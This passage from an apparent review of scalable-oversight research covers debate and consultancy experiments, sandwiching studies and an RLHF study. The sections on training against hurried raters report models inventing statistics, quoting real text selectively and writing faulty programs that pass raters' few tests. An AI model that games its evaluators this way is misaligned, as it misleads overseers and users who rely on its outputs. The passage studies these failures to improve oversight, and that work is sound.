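A year later, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), another group at New York University, got a positive result with the same set of questions in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Judges saw only the debaters' arguments and the story quotations they selected, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, judges could ask questions, state how likely they thought each answer was, and decide whether to continue.

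The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with experience of Jewish legal argument. All were employees of the university, and the judges earned an hourly wage regardless of their results. They competed on a leaderboard with the following score:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued)

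A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. A judge who continues twice and then gives the right answer 80% scores −0.42. If that judge instead gives the right answer only 5%, the score is −4.42, a heavy penalty for being confidently wrong.

The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who has a 50% chance of being assigned to defend the wrong answer. The consultant could write and quote twice as much per round as each debater. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and they revealed only 3.5% of the story.

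The ten-point difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the calculation treated every session as independent even though the same few people took part repeatedly. The researchers also introduced consultancy several months after they began collecting debates, so the debate and consultancy sessions differed in more than the protocol.

The judges' errors help explain the difference. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. When judges got debates wrong, the most common reason was that the honest debater had overlooked an important argument or piece of evidence (46% of cases). Judges missed a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of cases, and in a third they ended the debate after one round or right after changing their minds, before anyone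 could respond. Requiring one more round would prevent these early endings, a kind of error specific to contractors, although these judges were not ordinary contractors.

Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. A debater can usually settle a question about a short story with a few quotations, but can rarely settle a physics question that way.

### Did the judges or the protocol make the difference?

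The three experiments used the same source of questions but differed in almost everything else.

| | Mechanical Turk judges, 2022 | Upwork judges, 2022 | University judges, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 194 workers who passed a reading test | The best 16 of 32 freelancers | 19 debaters, researchers and students |
| Access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for five minutes | Only quotations |
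| Exchange | One argument per side | One argument and one counter-argument per side | As many rounds as the judge wanted, with questions |
| Comparison | The story, with or without quotations from both sides | The story and quotations from both sides | One expert, who defended the wrong answer half the time |
| Effect of debate | None or slightly negative | None or slightly negative | 10 points more accurate |

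Better judging does not explain the change well, because the same people judged both debates and consultancies in 2023, and greater skill should have raised accuracy in both. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, these judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so even skilled judges got no measurable benefit from debate when the debaters were weak. GPT-4 offered less than half as many quotations as the human experts and often repeated the ones it had used.

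Individual skill mattered within the project. The better half of the judges were right in at least 90% of the human debates they judged, and the top two were right in all 36 of theirs. Nobody has tested whether Mechanical Turk workers would do as well under the same rules, so a threshold of the kind Irving and Askell described remains possible.

Michael and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the protocol. Their debaters had to expect another round in which the opponent could expose a lie, their judges could ask for clarification, and hiding the story forced judges to rely on the debate. They say the judges in both earlier studies had 90 seconds with the story, but the Upwork judges had five minutes, which strengthens their point because those judges depended on the debaters even less.

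The condition researchers compared debate with is probably just as important. In both 2022 studies, judges who read the arguments did no better than judges who saw only the story and quotations chosen by writers on both sides. Those quotations already included contrary evidence selected by an opponent, so the comparison measured only what the arguments added. In consultancy, by contrast, all the evidence comes from one side. If debate helps mainly by bringing out evidence a liar would leave out, both sets of results make sense, and the benefit of quotations to the Mechanical Turk workers counts in debate's favor. Similarly, in the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, described above, quotations helped workers more consistently than explanations and verdicts did.

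Consultancy is also a harsh comparison. Dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time. For overall accuracy to be 74%, judges must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. If those two rates stayed the same and the consultant were right with probability p, the judge's accuracy would be

accuracy = 0.60 + 0.28p

Consultancy matches debate's accuracy of 84% when the consultant is right about 86% of the time. A judge advised by a model that is right nine times out of ten could do as well with consultancy as with debate. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that a model trained with RLHF may be right more than half the time, and called consultancy a worst case. The worst case still matters for safety, because average accuracy is a poor measure of how often a judge will believe a model that is wrong.

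### Debates between models

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design, again hiding the stories from the judges, but its debaters were language models. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had only the question and the two answers. Language models acting as judges were right about 76% of the time, well below the 92.5% for a model that could read the story.

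Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by having them write several arguments and submit the most convincing one. Model judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Models trained to be helpful tend to be good at defending right answers and bad at defending wrong ones, so consultants with the wrong answer had the most room to improve. This supports the suspicion that debate showed no advantage with GPT-4 in 2023 partly because GPT-4 was bad at lying.

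In these experiments the debaters' advantage was access to a text, whereas an expert's advantage is more often understanding something the judge does not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) came closer to this situation by showing the judge the whole problem and a proposed solution. Every judge was a language model weaker than the one it supervised. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles with known answers, so the researchers could check every verdict.

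The researchers also made the comparison fairer. In both debate and consultancy, the same "proposer" wrote a solution and argued for it. Debate added a "critic" that chose whether to agree, so no model had to defend an answer it had not chosen. The researchers scored judges on how well they recognized both correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge could not do well by approving everything.

Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five model pairings, mostly by making judges less likely to approve wrong solutions. It had no effect in the other two. In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. Neither was true with OpenAI's gpt-oss models. The judge had checked the work itself in 82% of its correct verdicts on consultancies,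 but in only 31% of those on debates.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues point out, and the pairings where debate helped also involved the most capable models. But the condition could explain the Upwork result. Judges who could look up the answer in the story may have had little more to learn from the arguments.

The critic's opening statement accounted for nearly all of the improvement. When the researchers removed the later speeches from the successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. Questions from the judge made no significant difference in preliminary tests, and the researchers note that Khan and colleagues had found the same. Turn-taking, which distinguishes debate from a single critique, therefore contributed little when judges could see the problem. It might still matter during training, when the prospect of a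 rebuttal could discourage a model from lying.

Other recent trials with model judges have been less favorable to debate. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which debate had weak or no effects on tasks where no information was hidden from the judge. They also cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, who compared four kinds of oversight contest between models of different strengths. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but the success rate in all four fell as the supervised model became stronger.

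## Sandwiching, and the two participants who were left out

Debate researchers had to make their judges ignorant, usually by hiding a story from them. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a more general way to study supervisors who know less than the model they supervise. Researchers would choose a task the model could do better than one group of people but worse than another. The less knowledgeable group would try to get good work out of the model, and the experts would check the result. Cotra called this "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups.

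Cotra's main example was medical advice. GPT-3 had learned from far more writing about illness than most people ever read, and she thought it could probably give better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But OpenAI had trained it to continue text, so it might answer a medical question the way a badly informed forum user would. Cotra asked how people who understood less about medicine than GPT-3 could get its best advice, and how they would know when they had it.

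Bowman and colleagues, who later tried the design at Anthropic, suggest a simple first attempt in which people ask the model the same question in many ways and accept only answers that it gives consistently and for consistent reasons. They don't expect this to work every time. If GPT-3 had learned the false explanation about ibuprofen from hundreds of websites, it might well have repeated it to everyone who asked.

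### Keeping the experts out

The non-experts may not use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. Without this rule the medical problem would be fairly easy, because researchers could train the model on the answers of good doctors. That might make a useful product, but they would learn nothing about supervising a model on questions that no doctor can answer. Cotra also suggested having people who can't program supervise a coding model, and people who barely know French supervise translations into French. In each case, researchers would first train the model with experts' feedback to find out how well it could do, then try to match that result without the experts.

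This gives poorly informed raters a new role. In OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, disagreement between raters and researchers was a problem that the team worked hard to remove. In a sandwiching experiment, the raters' ignorance is what the researchers want to study. The non-experts represent humanity at a time when models know more than anyone, and the experts check the results, which no one will be able to do by then. If a laboratory trained its raters until they knew as much as the experts, it would get better labels but would no longer have non-experts to study.

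For the analogy to hold, Bowman and colleagues require non-experts who understand the task, try in good faith, and lack only some crucial knowledge or skill. If participants were hurried or badly briefed, the experiment would mostly measure how well the researchers had managed them.

Cotra expected a successful method to combine several kinds of help. Models could explain technical terms or summarize research, many people could each work on a small part of a problem, and researchers could get better at separating workers' good judgments from their mistakes. If the same combination worked in several subjects and for people of different skill levels, she saw no particular reason for it to fail once models became slightly better than the best experts.

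### Doubts among the first readers

One commenter thought the most likely failure was a model that learns to look good to its supervisors without being good. On this view, a project that measured its success entirely by human feedback would be useless or even harmful. It would also produce the most impressive demonstrations, because outputs that appeal to raters also appeal to investors. The commenter liked sandwiching because the experts' final check could expose the problem, as long as the experts had played no part in the training. But the commenter saw an 80% chance that nobody would find a method that works across subjects without major conceptual progress.

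Cotra agreed about the experts and said she should have stressed the point more, but she disagreed about the demonstrations. She thought a successful sandwiching experiment would impress machine learning researchers more than a model trained on ordinary human feedback would, and that even failed attempts might lead to the missing concepts.

The commenter replied that looking impressive is much easier than solving a hard problem, and compared sandwiching to hiring a lawyer to draft a business contract. The lawyer knows the law and the business owner knows what the contract is for, but an owner who was also a lawyer would usually end up with a better contract. People haven't closed this gap despite having had centuries to do so.

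Another reader objected to treating the experts as the standard. On moral questions, crowdworkers and experts may disagree without either group being wrong. A method that made the crowdworkers' model give the experts' answers would then count as a success even if it had only overruled the crowdworkers. This is less of a worry for medicine or code, where both groups want roughly the same thing.

Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, commented on a draft. Eliezer Yudkowsky saw sandwiching as a possible test of whether a system fools its users. Researchers could try to build a system that doesn't fool gullible people, then ask people who are harder to fool to check its answers. But he warned that a method might work only because the model was too weak to model human psychology in detail, or because the researchers had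 not optimized it very hard. He wanted them to state such conditions before anyone declared the problem solved. He was also more hopeful about approaches that look inside the model, since GPT-3's medical knowledge was somewhere in its parameters and nobody knew where.

Evan Hubinger worried that getting GPT-3 to give good medical advice would take a lot of engineering specific to medicine, and he would have preferred people to work directly on getting it to answer truthfully. Cotra replied that researchers who aimed at honesty might spend their time correcting errors that people can already notice. Hubinger thought this was a good point and liked the proposal more, though he still expected a lot of useless product engineering.

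### Ten people and a chat assistant

Bowman and colleagues avoided most of that engineering by using two existing sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU draws largely on practice tests for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY's questions are about stories that the debate experiments also used. Reading one of these stories normally takes 15 to 30 minutes, so the researchers limited participants to five minutes. They wanted to show that careful people answer such questions badly on their own but much better with a model's help.

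The data-labeling company Surge AI selected and trained ten participants, five for each set of questions, and paid them at least $20 an hour. The participants earned no bonus for right answers, but the researchers thought that all of them made a serious effort, and each sent several pages of questions and comments. Each participant answered 100 questions with an assistant and then a different 100 without it or any other outside help.

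The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful. Participants could ask it anything and could restart the conversation when they suspected it had confidently told them something false.

| | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57% | 49% |
| Participants alone, combined vote | 66% | 50% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
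| Model, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| Participants with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Participants with the model, combined vote | 78% | 86% |
| Published estimates for experts or untimed readers | 90% | 94% |

Participants did better with the assistant than either they or the model had done alone. On MMLU, they learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or its long chains of reasoning. Some asked for definitions before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer would not influence them early on. Others turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and restarted the conversation between questions. On QuALITY, they often asked for a quotation and then looked it up in the story.

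They also became too confident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. The combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, and was wrong on about 16 of those 84. If a laboratory had trained a model on these answers, the confidence ratings would not have helped it find those errors.

### What the experiment simplified

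In Cotra's design, the non-experts train the model until they are satisfied with it. The experts then compare it with a model trained under their own supervision. Bowman and colleagues used a looser version in which participants could talk to the model but not change it, and an answer key replaced the experts.

"Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models" argues that not training the model during the experiment is a minor limitation, because people who can reliably get good answers out of a model could later use those answers to train it. Using an answer key in place of experts is a greater limitation, since it restricts the method to questions with one agreed answer. Medical advice, for example, usually runs to several paragraphs, and an expert may have to judge what it leaves out.

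A third departure was to show participants the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked. The feedback probably taught them few facts, because the questions were varied. Their accuracy with the assistant rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of their work. Participants also answered the unaided questions last, so any benefit from practice would have made the assistant look less useful.

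But the feedback removed one of the hardest parts of scalable oversight, which is deciding without an answer key when a method is reliable enough to use. A participant who sees the assistant fail at arithmetic a few times can stop relying on it for arithmetic. People supervising a model that knew more medicine than any doctor would not get such feedback. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged this and planned to let participants practice on a different task in later work.

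### The two who did not need help

The published human scores come from only eight of the ten participants. On each task, one person working alone did far better than the other four. These two people scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, respectively, each beating the model's best score. Bowman and colleagues left them out because including them would probably have violated a key assumption of sandwiching, that participants lack some knowledge or skill the model can provide. The researchers could not completely rule out cheating, but their other dealings with the pair suggested that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

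Putting them back in changes the unaided averages as follows:

MMLU: (4 × 57.2 + 84) / 5 = 62.6%

QuALITY: (4 × 48.6 + 89) / 5 = 56.7%

Both averages are still below the model's best scores of 66% and 67%. The paper does not give the pair's scores with the assistant, so the assisted averages can't be corrected in the same way. If the assistant made no difference to the pair's scores, the average improvement would fall from 18 points to 15 on MMLU and from 28 to 23 on QuALITY, and the main result would still hold.

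Two people working without the assistant did at least as well as assisted groups that pooled their answers. On MMLU, one person scored 84%, while a group of four with the assistant scored 78%. On QuALITY, the figures were 89% and 86%. With 100 questions in each condition, these differences could be due to chance. A laboratory that only wanted accurate labels in 2022 could have looked for more people like these two, much as OpenAI had selected its best summary raters two years earlier.

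Bowman and colleagues call the exclusion a "real but unavoidable selection effect" and point out that it makes cases where the assistant doesn't help harder to notice. They could have partly avoided it by screening candidates on separate questions with a cutoff fixed in advance, instead of removing people after seeing their results. They could also have reported the pair's assisted scores separately, which might have shown whether using a model lowers the scores of people who are more knowledgeable than the model.

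### Who counts as a non-expert?

Two out of ten is only a rough estimate of how many people in the population Surge AI recruited from could beat the model. The true share might plausibly have been anywhere from 3% to 56%. Even 3% would matter to a laboratory that hires hundreds of raters, because the laboratory could give the hardest questions to the few who don't need help.

The two participants had no jobs or qualifications that marked them as experts. The researchers hired ten people in the same way and used their scores to identify the non-experts. "Non-expert" therefore describes how a person compares with a particular model on a particular task. The trivia enthusiast who beat the 2022 assistant could, with the same knowledge, be a suitable non-expert in an experiment with a stronger model.

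Participants also lacked the answers for different reasons on the two tasks. On MMLU they lacked knowledge that more thinking would mostly not have supplied, whereas on QuALITY they lacked time, and another 20 minutes with the story would usually have been enough. The time limit imitates a capability gap with a constraint that would ordinarily be contractor-specific. A researcher who drew up criteria for sandwiching projects in 2021 had warned that such artificial restrictions would weaken the analogy, and the speed-reader shows how easily it can fail.

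This affects what kinds of help will work. A rater who has run out of time can still recognize the right answer, so a quotation from the right page can be enough. Participants on MMLU had no text to check and sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible, which may be one reason the assistant helped them less. They were in much the same position as a rater who opens a drug reference and cannot understand it, so the MMLU result is better evidence about capability gaps than the larger improvement on QuALITY is.

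### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

The MMLU result may have a simpler explanation than skillful questioning. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the conversations from the 2022 experiment. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one. In a second set of data from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Participants who restarted the conversation, as the cross-examination strategy requires, were also less likely to be right. There was no such pattern on QuALITY.

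People probably talked longer about harder questions, so these figures don't show that questioning the assistant did any harm. But they fit a strategy with no questioning, in which participants answer when they know the answer and otherwise believe the model.

A rough calculation shows how far this strategy could have taken them. Suppose a participant knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses among four options on the others. Working alone, the participant's accuracy is

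k + (1 − k) / 4

An accuracy of 57.2% implies that k is about 0.43. If the participant instead believes the model whenever they don't know, and the model is right with probability m, accuracy becomes

k + (1 − k) × m

With m at 57.2%, this comes to 76%, and the assisted participants scored 75%. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, five points less than they achieved, so checking quotations may have helped. The estimates somewhat overstate what participants would score by deferring to the model, because questions that people can't answer are probably harder than average for the model too. Some of the improvement on MMLU may therefore have come from good questioning.

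Deference of this kind becomes less useful as models improve. The person adds k × (1 − m) to the model's accuracy, m. With k at 0.43, that is 18 points for a model that is right 57.2% of the time but only two points for one that is right 95% of the time. Recchia and colleagues also argue, in general terms, that the human contributes facts the model lacks and that later models lack fewer of them.

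They also cite a 2024 review in which Vaccaro and colleagues examined more than 100 experiments on people working with AI. The combination usually beat both the people and the AI when the people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. On MMLU in 2022, the participants and the model had performed equally well on their own.

### When the model knows more

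Recchia and colleagues then tested people who had little to contribute. They recruited 192 participants through Prolific, a website for online studies, and gave each person four questions, each with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could discuss the questions with GPT-3.5, which had already answered three of each person's four questions correctly. The instructions included the questioning strategies that had seemed to work in 2022.

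Participants were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% if they had accepted all its original answers. The model was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and participants got 72 of these right. But on roughly 100 of the 576 questions where the model was right, they chose the other answer or remained undecided.

Answering only the questions they knew would not have helped the participants much, because they were bad at recognizing which ones those were. When they said at the start that they were doing more than guessing, they were right 60% of the time, well below the model's 75%.

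In 20 of the 72 successful conversations, GPT-3.5 happened to support the right answer this time, without any obvious contradiction. In 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from several replies, or did both. This shows that some people can supervise a model by questioning it. However, Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions won't work on a model that is consistently wrong or deceives people competently.

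Half the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers, much like a one-round debate. They did better than the others on the questions the model had got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference in how much the two groups improved was not statistically significant.

These participants had spent a median of about seven minutes on each question and could not look anything up, which might explain their results. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people far more time and access to the web. They hired 106 British freelancers through Upwork, choosing people who had already completed a small version of the task conscientiously. Each freelancer answered 48 questions over several weeks. For every question, they gave an initial estimate, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and then spent about 20 minutes searching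 the web. The freelancers knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Its actual accuracy was again 75%.

Some of them also saw a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Another ten people did the same research without seeing anything from GPT-4.

| What participants had | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 73% | 12 points |
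| Web search and GPT-4's answer | 74% | 4 points |
| Web search, GPT-4's answer and its research suggestions | 73% | 6 points |

The averages are almost the same, but scores varied more among the ten people without GPT-4. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who saw its answers, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. If the 106 had varied as much as these ten, about a dozen of them would be expected to reach 88%. Instead, almost all of them scored close to GPT-4's own accuracy. Seeing its answers seems to have raised the scores of people who would have done badly and lowered the scores of those who would have done very well.

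This conclusion is tentative because the researchers recruited the ten separately and did not assign people to that group at random. But it gives some idea of what the missing scores from 2022 might have shown. It also suggests that some non-experts could answer the questions, since two people found most of the answers with a search engine.

Recchia and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 72 records of the best two participants' research to teach it how those two worked. On 362 other questions, the trained model did no better than GPT-4o did when asked directly.

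### Does checking an answer make people believe it?

The freelancers grew more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence that supports what one already believes. A false answer can contain many true statements, and someone who confirms a few of them may start to trust the conclusion too, even though it depends on a statement they did not check. A rater who confirmed the true parts of the false answer about ibuprofen could become more convinced that the combination is safe.

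Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but the study did not isolate it. Some questions may have been misleading in themselves, so that anyone who researched them would have tended toward the wrong answer. Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to do their research before or after seeing the model's responses.

Better pay did not solve the problem. The first 67 freelancers earned $17.50 for each question they completed, whether or not their answer was right. The remaining 39 could earn another $15 for every right answer, and could also stop early or continue for longer than 20 minutes. Their average accuracy was still about 75%, and they too became more confident in wrong answers. The research suggestions slightly lowered accuracy in the first group, from 74% to 72%, and had no measurable effect in the second. Specialists who reviewed the suggestions thought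 only about 40% were likely to point a non-expert in a useful direction.

These people were selected to some extent, and they had time, sources and eventually a strong incentive, so it is hard to blame their failure to beat the model on bad management. They lacked a reliable way to tell which of the model's answers to doubt.

Recchia and colleagues warn that experiments on other oversight methods often hide the model's preferred answer from the judge, while people who evaluate a model at work will usually know it or be able to guess. If they expect the model to be competent, they may believe its answer before a debate or critique begins. The researchers therefore recommend comparing any new method with "open consultancy", in which a model argues for the answer it prefers instead of an assigned one. In 2025, they knew of no published method that had outperformed open consultancy with human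 judges and a modern frontier model as the consultant.

### A sandwich with simulated non-experts

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) later applied the design to users who ask an AI to build a website and know what they want but can't describe it well. A user might write only "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform", leaving the model to guess at hundreds of details. Reading the finished code would not help the user much, so the researchers studied an earlier stage, when the model writes a document listing what the site should do.

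Their system breaks the project into a tree of topics, such as how users log in or how pages look on a phone. For each topic, it asks the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also reply that they don't know or don't care. The system summarizes the answers, uses them to revise the remaining topics, and writes the document at the end. As in the book-summary project, a person makes many small judgments and never has to judge the whole at once, but here the person makes them before the model does the work.

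Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 37 projects. They measured the share of the user's requirements that the final document met.

| Model writing the document | No questions | Free conversation | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

The paper's headline improvement of 54% comes from comparing the last two figures for Gemini, where free conversation did worse than asking no questions. The relative improvement over asking no questions was 39% for GPT-5, 19% for Gemini and 4% for Claude. Even the best documents missed a third of what the user wanted.

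Language models filled most of the human roles. DeepSeek-R1 acted as the user, instructed to behave like a non-expert, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 did the scoring. The researchers checked the simulated users against real interactions, ran the system with human users, and had people judge some of the finished websites. But the main results depend on how well DeepSeek-R1 can imitate a user with less expertise than it has.

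The simulated user also had the complete list of requirements, which another model had compiled from a real website, so it could recognize the right option whenever the system offered it. A person who has never run a website may not know whether they need a particular feature, and may agree to it because the question makes it sound standard. Bowman and colleagues saw real participants accept plausible false claims in this way, and a simulated user who already has the answers is a poor test of how often that happens.

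## Models trained against hurried raters

OpenAI's 2019 summarizer learned to copy because its raters approved of copying. Nakano and colleagues later warned that training could teach a model to choose citations because they are persuasive, and Saunders and colleagues warned that it could favor flaws no critic can explain. If they were right, raters should approve a larger share of a model's answers as training continues, even if the share of correct answers doesn't rise.

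Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with human raters and two tasks that have known answers. The raters had three minutes to judge an answer to a reading question and ten minutes to judge a program. These limits applied only when people evaluated the models before and after training. The training rewards came from other sources, so the models misled the time-limited raters without having been trained on their judgments.

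### Where the rewards came from

The reading questions came from QuALITY, with the answer options reduced to the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. A small model, Llama 2 7B, had to choose one and argue for it. Wen and colleagues trained it in two separate runs. The first used a reward model trained on human judgments of arguments from Khan and colleagues' debate experiments, where judges had no time limit. The second used a reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies to their own prompts.

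The programming problems came from APPS, a benchmark that checks each solution with an average of 34 tests. There were too few human ratings of such programs to train a reward model, so the researchers observed their raters in a pilot. Raters typically wrote two or three simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the benchmark's two simplest tests for that problem. This rule predicted a rater's verdict almost as well as another rater's verdict did (a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63), and better than the program's correctness did (0.49).

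For the final evaluation, 35 freelancers from Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the reading answers. Ten engineering and computer science students with Python experience judged the programs. The researchers had hired ten more people for each task but dropped them after a training phase for low accuracy, carelessness or cheating. Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading answer and $1.50 for a wrong one, and up to $9 for a verdict on a program. They could consult the full story or run the program on their own tests.

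### More approval, but no more right answers

| | Reading, reward from debate judges | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

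The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the later errors were not on harder questions. In the first column, raters were wrong more than half the time.

For the Chatbot Arena run, Wen and colleagues also report that correctness fell by 1.8 points, which is enough to work out where the extra approvals went. A rater can make two kinds of error, approving a wrong answer or rejecting a right one. The change in the error rate is the sum of the changes in these two:

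change in false approvals + change in false rejections = 7.4

The gap between approval and correctness equals false approvals minus false rejections, and it grew by 9.4 + 1.8 points:

change in false approvals − change in false rejections = 11.2

Solving the two equations gives 9.3 more false approvals and 1.9 fewer false rejections per 100 answers. The other cells follow from the totals.

| Change per 100 answers | Rater approves | Rater rejects or is unsure | Total |
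|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | +0.1 | −1.9 | −1.8 |
| Answer is wrong | +9.3 | −7.5 | +1.8 |
| Total | +9.4 | −9.4 | 0 |

Almost all of the additional approval went to wrong answers. A laboratory that looked only at the bottom row would have concluded that the model had improved by nine points. Some of the change may have come from raters who would previously have been unsure, since Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as not approving.

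In programming, approval and the error rate rose by nearly the same amount. If correctness had not changed, nearly all the additional approvals would have gone to faulty programs.

Low effort does not explain these results. Raters used their full three minutes on the reading answers both before and after the model was trained. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for more than 70% of raters on the reading task and for 90% on programming, so the effect wasn't due to a few gullible people.

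### How the answers misled people

Both the original reading model and the trained one made up evidence, but raters often found the original's evidence irrelevant or nonsensical. The trained model's evidence was more convincing. It defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented statistics, and a rater cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The trained model also contradicted itself less. The original sometimes started out arguing for one answer and ended up arguing for the other, which made the mistake easy to spot.

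Other arguments used real text selectively. One question was whether the Belphins, the rulers of Earth in a science fiction story, were robots or aliens. Both models wrongly chose aliens and picked passages to support that answer. A rater rejected the original model's passage as irrelevant but wrote that the trained model had provided "the evidence needed". Checking that the passage was in the story would not have exposed the error, as with the persuasive citations discussed earlier.

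The trained programming model wrote faulty programs that passed every test a rater tried, usually three to five, while the original model's faulty programs tended to fail the first test. In one case, the rater accepted a program from the trained model that passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and rejected one from the original model that passed 58.3%.

The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on testing. The programs also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters looked for first. In one problem, the program had to determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give everyone in line the right change. The original model's solution had a line that could crash the program, and raters noticed it. The trained model's solution was also wrong but had no such line, and it passed all five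 of the rater's tests.

Wen and colleagues warned that developers who spot-check a model's output could be fooled in the same way. They also tried to detect the faulty programs from the model's internal activity. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own model.

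### What the reward model could not see

Wen and colleagues presented their training as a standard RLHF pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll disputed this in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* (2025), after inspecting the code and rerunning part of the experiment. They found that the reward models for the reading task received only the question, the two options and the argument. Without the story, these models could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was correct.

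The model being trained couldn't read much of each story either, because the code cut each one to its first 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether these openings contained enough information to settle the question, and it judged that 88.6% of those in the training set did not. Before training, the model was accurate about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It could do little to raise its reward except argue more persuasively.

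Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, rewrote the prompts and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, training raised accuracy to over 70%.

They attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but one of their tests complicates this. When they kept the newer model and prompts but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as reward rose. They took this to mean that reward hacking had disappeared. But a model that guesses the answer and gets better at defending its guess could still mislead people, and they did not show the model's arguments to any raters.

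The critique is weaker for programming. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solution length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the experiment, and said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers said they had left out the stories deliberately, to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document. They pointed out that judges in earlier debate experiments had not seen the stories either. They also said they had never instructed the model to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so. But those judges could see which quotations were genuine, and many also heard from an opponent. A rater's lack of time is also no reason to hide the story from the model that has to answer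 the question. The reading result is therefore good evidence about training on a reward that can't detect truth, but we can't infer much from it about how often ordinary RLHF produces such a reward.

A control experiment by Wen and colleagues helps separate the effect of the reward from that of the time limit. They trained the models again, rewarding only correct answers or programs that passed every test, and had people evaluate them under the same time limits. Correctness improved, and false approvals increased much less than with the original reward. The flawed reward must therefore have caused most of the difference. On the reading task, though, the smaller increase was partly because this model had never learned to argue well, so its explanations often left raters unsure.

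The time limit probably still made the errors more common. At a normal pace, a rater could read less than a fifth of a typical QuALITY story in three minutes. The researchers did not vary the limit or compare raters of different ability, so how much the limit contributed is unknown.

### Approval from ChatGPT's users

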